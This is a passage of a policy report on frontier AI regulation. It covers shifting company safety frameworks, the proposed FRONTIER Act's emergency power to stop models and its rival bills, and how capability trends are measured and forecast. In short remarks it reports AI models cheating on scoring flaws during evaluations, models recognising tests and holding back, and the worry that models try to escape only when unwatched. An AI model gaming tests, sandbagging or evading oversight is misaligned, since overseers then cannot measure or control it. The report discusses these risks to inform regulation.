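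The Opus 4 decision is a limited precedent because Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards. A company that controls both the threshold and the safeguards can stay in compliance by changing either one. Anthropic was cautious this time, to its own disadvantage, but about a week before the release it had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

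### How the companies' promises have changed

When Karnofsky wrote his paper in September 2024, three companies had detailed frameworks. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It promised to release only models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that remained critical. Anthropic promised to pause release and development as needed until its safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind listed the capabilities it would watch for but planned to choose safeguards case by case, and it kept the option of adding other protections instead of pausing. Sixteen companies had promised that by early 2025 they would set up such frameworks.

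OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the risks it tracked and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind moved in the other direction on persuasion, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both companies were assessing the same technology, so at least one had probably misjudged the risk.

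Anthropic made the biggest retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since October 2024, it had qualified that promise with a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the promise, separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also committed the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that the world would be no safer if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

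That argument has some merit, because if a rival is only a few months behind, a company that pauses alone may delay a dangerous capability by only those few months. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested that voluntary commitments could include "escape clauses" for when someone who hadn't made them was close to building a more capable model. He also warned that such commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

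But if every company keeps its safeguards only as long as its rivals do, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition has been met. The reports Anthropic now publishes give outsiders more to examine than a bare promise did, but they don't commit the company to stop at any particular result, which was the main attraction of a trigger rule. A law could bind all the developers in its jurisdiction, which is a good reason to move these rules from company policy into law.

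### The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model

A company can restrict its own product on a suspicion, but a government that stops someone else's product must give reasons and usually defend them in court. The strength of a government's power to stop a model therefore depends on what officials must prove, who judges the proof, and whether the model stays in use during the dispute.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses these questions in more detail than any other federal proposal of 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered subjects such as AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*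 (2026) lists several existing bipartisan bills that the draft incorporated. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their risk thresholds and safeguards, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Days before the draft's release, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

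Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, as H.R. 9925. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a private assessor, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to judge whether their precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

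The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The process would go as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless there is no time, the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary has to demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
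3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

One provisional order and one final order could therefore together stop a model for up to 135 days. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. Afterwards, a federal court in Washington, D.C., could overturn the order if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide whether an order is arbitrary or capricious, judges ask whether the official considered the relevant facts and gave sensible reasons, not whether they would have made the same decision. Anyone who violated an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10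 years.

The government bears the burden of proof, but that burden is lighter than it sounds because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the hearing takes place before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The trigger is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways. Read literally, these definitions require the Secretary to show only that a real risk of disaster exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. Courts might read them more strictly, and Congress should clarify which reading it intends.

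The bill names harms rather than abilities and doesn't fix the safeguard in advance, so it isn't a trigger rule in Karnofsky's sense. Developers would set their own capability thresholds in published frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. A developer that changed its framework significantly would have 30 days to publish a justification. That rule would not have prevented the retreats of 2025 and 2026, but it would have required the companies to explain them.

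Officials could use the emergency power to create something closer to a trigger rule. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. The Secretary can also make a restriction apply only while specified safeguards are missing, and so could require measures like those on Claude Opus 4 instead of banning a model outright. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, and a provisional order doesn't need an assessment. Developers would know much better what to expect if Congress made publication compulsory.

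The coverage rules are also flawed, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If smaller models turned out to be as dangerous as Newsom feared, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

The bill does better on incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would be much more likely to cover an incident like the Hugging Face hack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, welcomes the pressure this would put on developers but points out that fewer reports could mean either that models have stopped trying to escape or that they have learned to try only when nobody is watching. The post also notes that the bill's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk, so many lesser incidents would lead only to a report.

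### Rival proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, rather than the Commerce Secretary, order emergency action. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

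In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had not published the bill's text.

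Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it harder to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported that month in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". The model would stay in use until the government persuaded the judge. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but it lets the Secretary stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. Even a few weeks' delay could matter if a model might help someone commit a mass killing. But an official who can stop a model without a judge can also misuse that power, for instance to punish a company that has fallen out with the administration.

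The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit seems like a reasonable compromise between these dangers, but it would be stronger if someone other than the Secretary conducted the hearing.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Developers would also have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the bill's wording.

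None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides, and on what proof | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Risk thresholds that developers set and publish | Developers, with fines for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, on "adequate evidence", with court review after a final order | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23; Trahan proposed revisions November 19 |
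| Senate draft (September) | Model judged unsafe | Federal government, with a right to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws | No text published as of mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, once the government has made its case | Overrides some state laws | Leaked; Anthropic promised to rewrite the override |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government; standard of proof not yet published | Lets states go further | Outline only |

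The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that, after the Hugging Face hack, Subramanyam also wanted to add provisions on containing models.

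Several of these proposals depend on outside assessors, few of whom exist yet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do the checking itself until a private market develops, and should always keep the authority to act. The FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision to the Secretary but rely on licensed private assessors from the start. It tries to keep them honest with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on their independence.

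### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, the federal override of state laws, has been at least as contentious as the power to stop models. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum standards into maximum ones.

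By July the sponsors had narrowed the override to state rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, and only where these concern catastrophic risk. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change resolved the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which then backed the bill. ARI still objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

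The July version is narrower, but its override has no end date. It blocks state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and it is unclear whether laws already in force count as new. The sponsors evidently think they do, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. The override would probably also block the independent testing that Newsom's office proposed in November. The proposed state power to order an emergency shutdown might survive, since it isn't on the bill's list of blocked subjects.

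The override would help evidence-gathering in some ways and hurt it in others. The federal incident reports would cover more than California's do, and they would go to a single office that could compare all the developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the assessors' reports and could sue developers who broke the federal rules. But SB 53's reports would stop before anyone had learned much from them, and no state could try a better system if the federal one worked badly. An override that expired after a few years, as in the June draft, would be easier to justify, because Congress would have to review what the federal reports had shown before renewing it.

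## How AI capability trends are measured

To set the threshold in a trigger rule, lawmakers need to know how fast models are improving. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it by testing successive generations of models and comparing the results. Their estimates depend on which tests they choose and how they turn the scores into a trend.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so it stands for how hard the task is. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

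1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times (using the geometric mean). If it has no reliable time for a task, it relies on an estimate.
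3. It gives the model tools and has it attempt every task several times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the curve passes 50%.
5. It plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line.

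The curve in the fourth step has this formula:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of length, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the success rate drops to 23%.

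The formula gives a success rate of 80% when *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by *b*, which is 0.6, gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is an hour halved 2.3 times, or about 12 minutes. The same model would still succeed one time in ten on tasks of nearly 13 hours.

The figure that matters depends on how the model is used. A company that hands its bookkeeping to a model needs high reliability, whereas a hacker who can see at once whether an attempt has worked may accept one success in ten. But retrying helps less than the curve suggests, because a model may fail the same task every time. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

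Two models are enough for a rough version of the fifth step. On the January 2026 suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used all the leading models since 2023 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, which means growth of less than fourfold a year.

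### Why the trend is firmer than the level

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than these growth rates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. The interval is wide because finding a model's limit requires tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks in the suite. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

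In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much other choices affect the result:

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon of the best models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Including tasks that are public | Little for most models; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them |

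A model's time horizon depends partly on the choice of curve fitted to its results, and a better record can produce a shorter horizon. When a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

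The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed the data with allowance for errors in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as an expert would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper, so the doubling time would stay the same.

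An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better people. If it did, long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and models have improved faster than the chart shows. Noise in the recorded times has the opposite effect. METR probably overestimated the times for the tasks recorded as longest, which makes the newest models look more capable than they are.

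Doublings of the time horizon are also probably not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, from GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore come from how time horizons are measured.

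### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear standard of success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. It also expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

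The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the difference makes the popular charts misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from a capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is a strong reason not to treat a horizon of some hours as a measure of what a model can do in an office or a laboratory, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the longer horizons were extrapolated. The problem is less of a concern for a legislature interested in hacking, because breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks than most work is.

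METR published an update in November 2026 that addresses part of the problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, conclude in its title that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

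### Capability indexes

Hundreds of benchmarks exist, but most are useful only for a few years. Early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them, so no single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. It borrows a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together:

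score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, so its ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. Model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore two units better than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark. As long as some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, a chain of such comparisons can link models that have no benchmark in common.

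The units are arbitrary, as they are for IQ. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, but a 22-point gain at the top of the scale is not necessarily as large an advance as one lower down. A straight line on the chart partly reflects how Epoch built the scale. The index is better suited to showing which of two models is stronger and whether a company has sped up relative to its own past.

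By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An index only averages the benchmarks in it, and few of those benchmarks resemble a job.

Epoch AI has also examined whether AI progress has accelerated. Three of the four measures it examined, including its own index and METR's horizons, accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent training has not concentrated on. If that is right, part of the acceleration on the other measures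 came from training models on the kind of work those measures test. The three measures that accelerated also overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent measures would be.

Researchers disagree about what the latest acceleration means. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 with unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

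In a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another reading. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's leading edge followed whichever was ahead. Anthropic's acceleration could then have come from its switch to reasoning models, a year after OpenAI's.

The two explanations have very different implications, because a company switches to a new training method once, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep doing so. Index scores can't show which explanation is right, because they would rise the same way under both. Records of how Anthropic trained its models and what its researchers used AI for might show this. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that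 METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

### Pretraining loss

Developers have a measure of their own that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average the results:

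loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three correct tokens in a text, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions. Almost any model could still predict text a little better, so loss can still show improvement after a benchmark has become too easy.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these losses and found the break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast, whereas the usual scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. A model that typically gave the right token a 50% probability would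 give it 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% after a year at the new one.

The evidence for the factor of seven is weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small, as OpenAI admits. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions one way it could happen. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would make the newer models look worse than they are and the early part of the line too flat. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem.

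A real drop may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep section shows a company catching up, and dividing the new slope by the old one exaggerates the change because the old slope was unusually flat. The average slope over the whole period would be a fairer baseline. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from bigger training runs.

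Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, which is its most serious weakness as a measure. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and that the 22-point gap between them on the capability index came largely from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's horizon went from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. A regulator tracking only pretraining loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

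OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless proposed using loss for something close to a trigger rule. Each company would promise not to pass a given loss level until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has reservations about using it as a limit. Companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Losses from different companies also can't be compared directly, because each uses its own text and tokens.

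### Government test series

Governments can test for dangers that private groups find hard to study. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has tested leading models since late 2023, some of them before release. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months.

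That is a little under threefold growth a year, compared with sevenfold on METR's suite. The two figures cover different tasks and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is a reason why a legislature should not apply one field's growth rate to another. The British figure is also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

Government testers, like all others, can measure only what they manage to get out of a model. Scores depend partly on the software that connects the model to its tools. When METR moved from its own software to Inspect, which the British institute developed, it ran the same tasks through both. The estimated horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences could have been due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly better with the old software.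 As Karnofsky warned, someone may later find a better way to bring out an ability, so low scores are weaker evidence than high ones, provided the testers have checked the high ones for cheating.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. If newer models hold back on tests more often than older ones, measured capability could level off while actual capability keeps rising. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, because it sometimes mentions the test, but a model can also recognize a test without writing that it has.

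### What a standing program would need

To base rules on a capability trend, a regulator would first need access to models that the public can't use. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. In May 2026, the list still did not include Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

METR tests some models before release, but on terms the developer agrees to. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days, about as long as a full set of horizon tests takes if little goes wrong. It ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23, and the public saw them on November 9, after Anthropic had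 a chance to edit the text. At the recent doubling time, the leading horizon would have grown by more than a quarter in those 47 days.

A law could guarantee a government agency a minimum testing period, cover models in internal use, and let the agency read confidential training records without publishing them. It could also let the agency keep a secret collection of text, have every developer's models predict it, and measure the loss per character. Losses would then be comparable between companies for the first time.

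Tests that have become too easy are hard to replace without disrupting the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour legal threshold only because METR changed the test. The change also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, so they calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while. METR tried this but re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A regulator could require developers to keep old models available to testers. The burden would be small, since the regulator would need the models for only a few weeks each time the tests changed.

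Narrower error ranges require more long tasks and more people to be timed doing them. After METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. If an agency paid three experts to do each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours, the work would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.8 million at $150 an hour, with more for failed attempts. The $1.8 million is less than 2% of SB 1047's cost threshold for a single model.

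The agency should publish the range with every estimate, and any rule triggered by the estimate must specify whether the lower limit, best estimate or upper limit has to pass the threshold. A ten-hour threshold would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 if applied to the best estimate of 12 hours, but not if applied to the lower limit of 5.3 hours. Heavier rules need stronger evidence, so an inexpensive safeguard should apply once the upper limit passes the threshold, and a ban on release only once the lower limit does.

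## How well AI progress has been forecast

Even a well-measured capability trend describes only existing models, so a legislature writing a rule for 2028 also has to make assumptions about models nobody has trained yet. Forecasters make these assumptions by extending a measured trend, pooling the answers of many informed people, or writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events could unfold. Enough forecasts made between 2022 and 2025 have reached their target dates to test each method.

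### Extending a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published by METR in March 2025, introduced time horizons. From 11 leading models released since 2019, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. It then extended this trend to estimate when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, and METR could not rule out that an AI with such a horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The models of 2024 and 2025 had improved faster, and if that pace continued, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026. METR had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven models.

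The forecast date for a one-month horizon is still in the future, but progress towards it can already be compared with the forecast. In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The main forecast implied three doublings over the next 21 months, which would have brought the best models to eight hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the main forecast was too low by a factor of five. At the current rate, the one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027, a year before the forecast interval begins.

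Measurements of such long horizons are rough, and METR has changed its tasks since 2025. But even if the true figure were only 20 hours, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

METR had warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend, which accounted for much of METR's uncertainty. The interval covered factors such as the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. The most important choice was which years' trend to extend, and seven models were too few to settle it. A legislator given an 80% interval should therefore ask what it leaves out.

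### Asking experts and forecasters

The 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticized also asked about nearer events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the organizers scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. They gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

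| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were correlated, since a better model tends to do better on every test, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but the correlation makes these figures too low.

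The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the formula either.

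A survey at the end of 2024 went better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
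| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

For a lawmaker worried about the harms in SB 1047, the errors in the forecasts matter more than the accurate predictions. Of the five benchmarks, the forecasters did worst on hacking. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons, and some thought companies would be reluctant to report alarming results.

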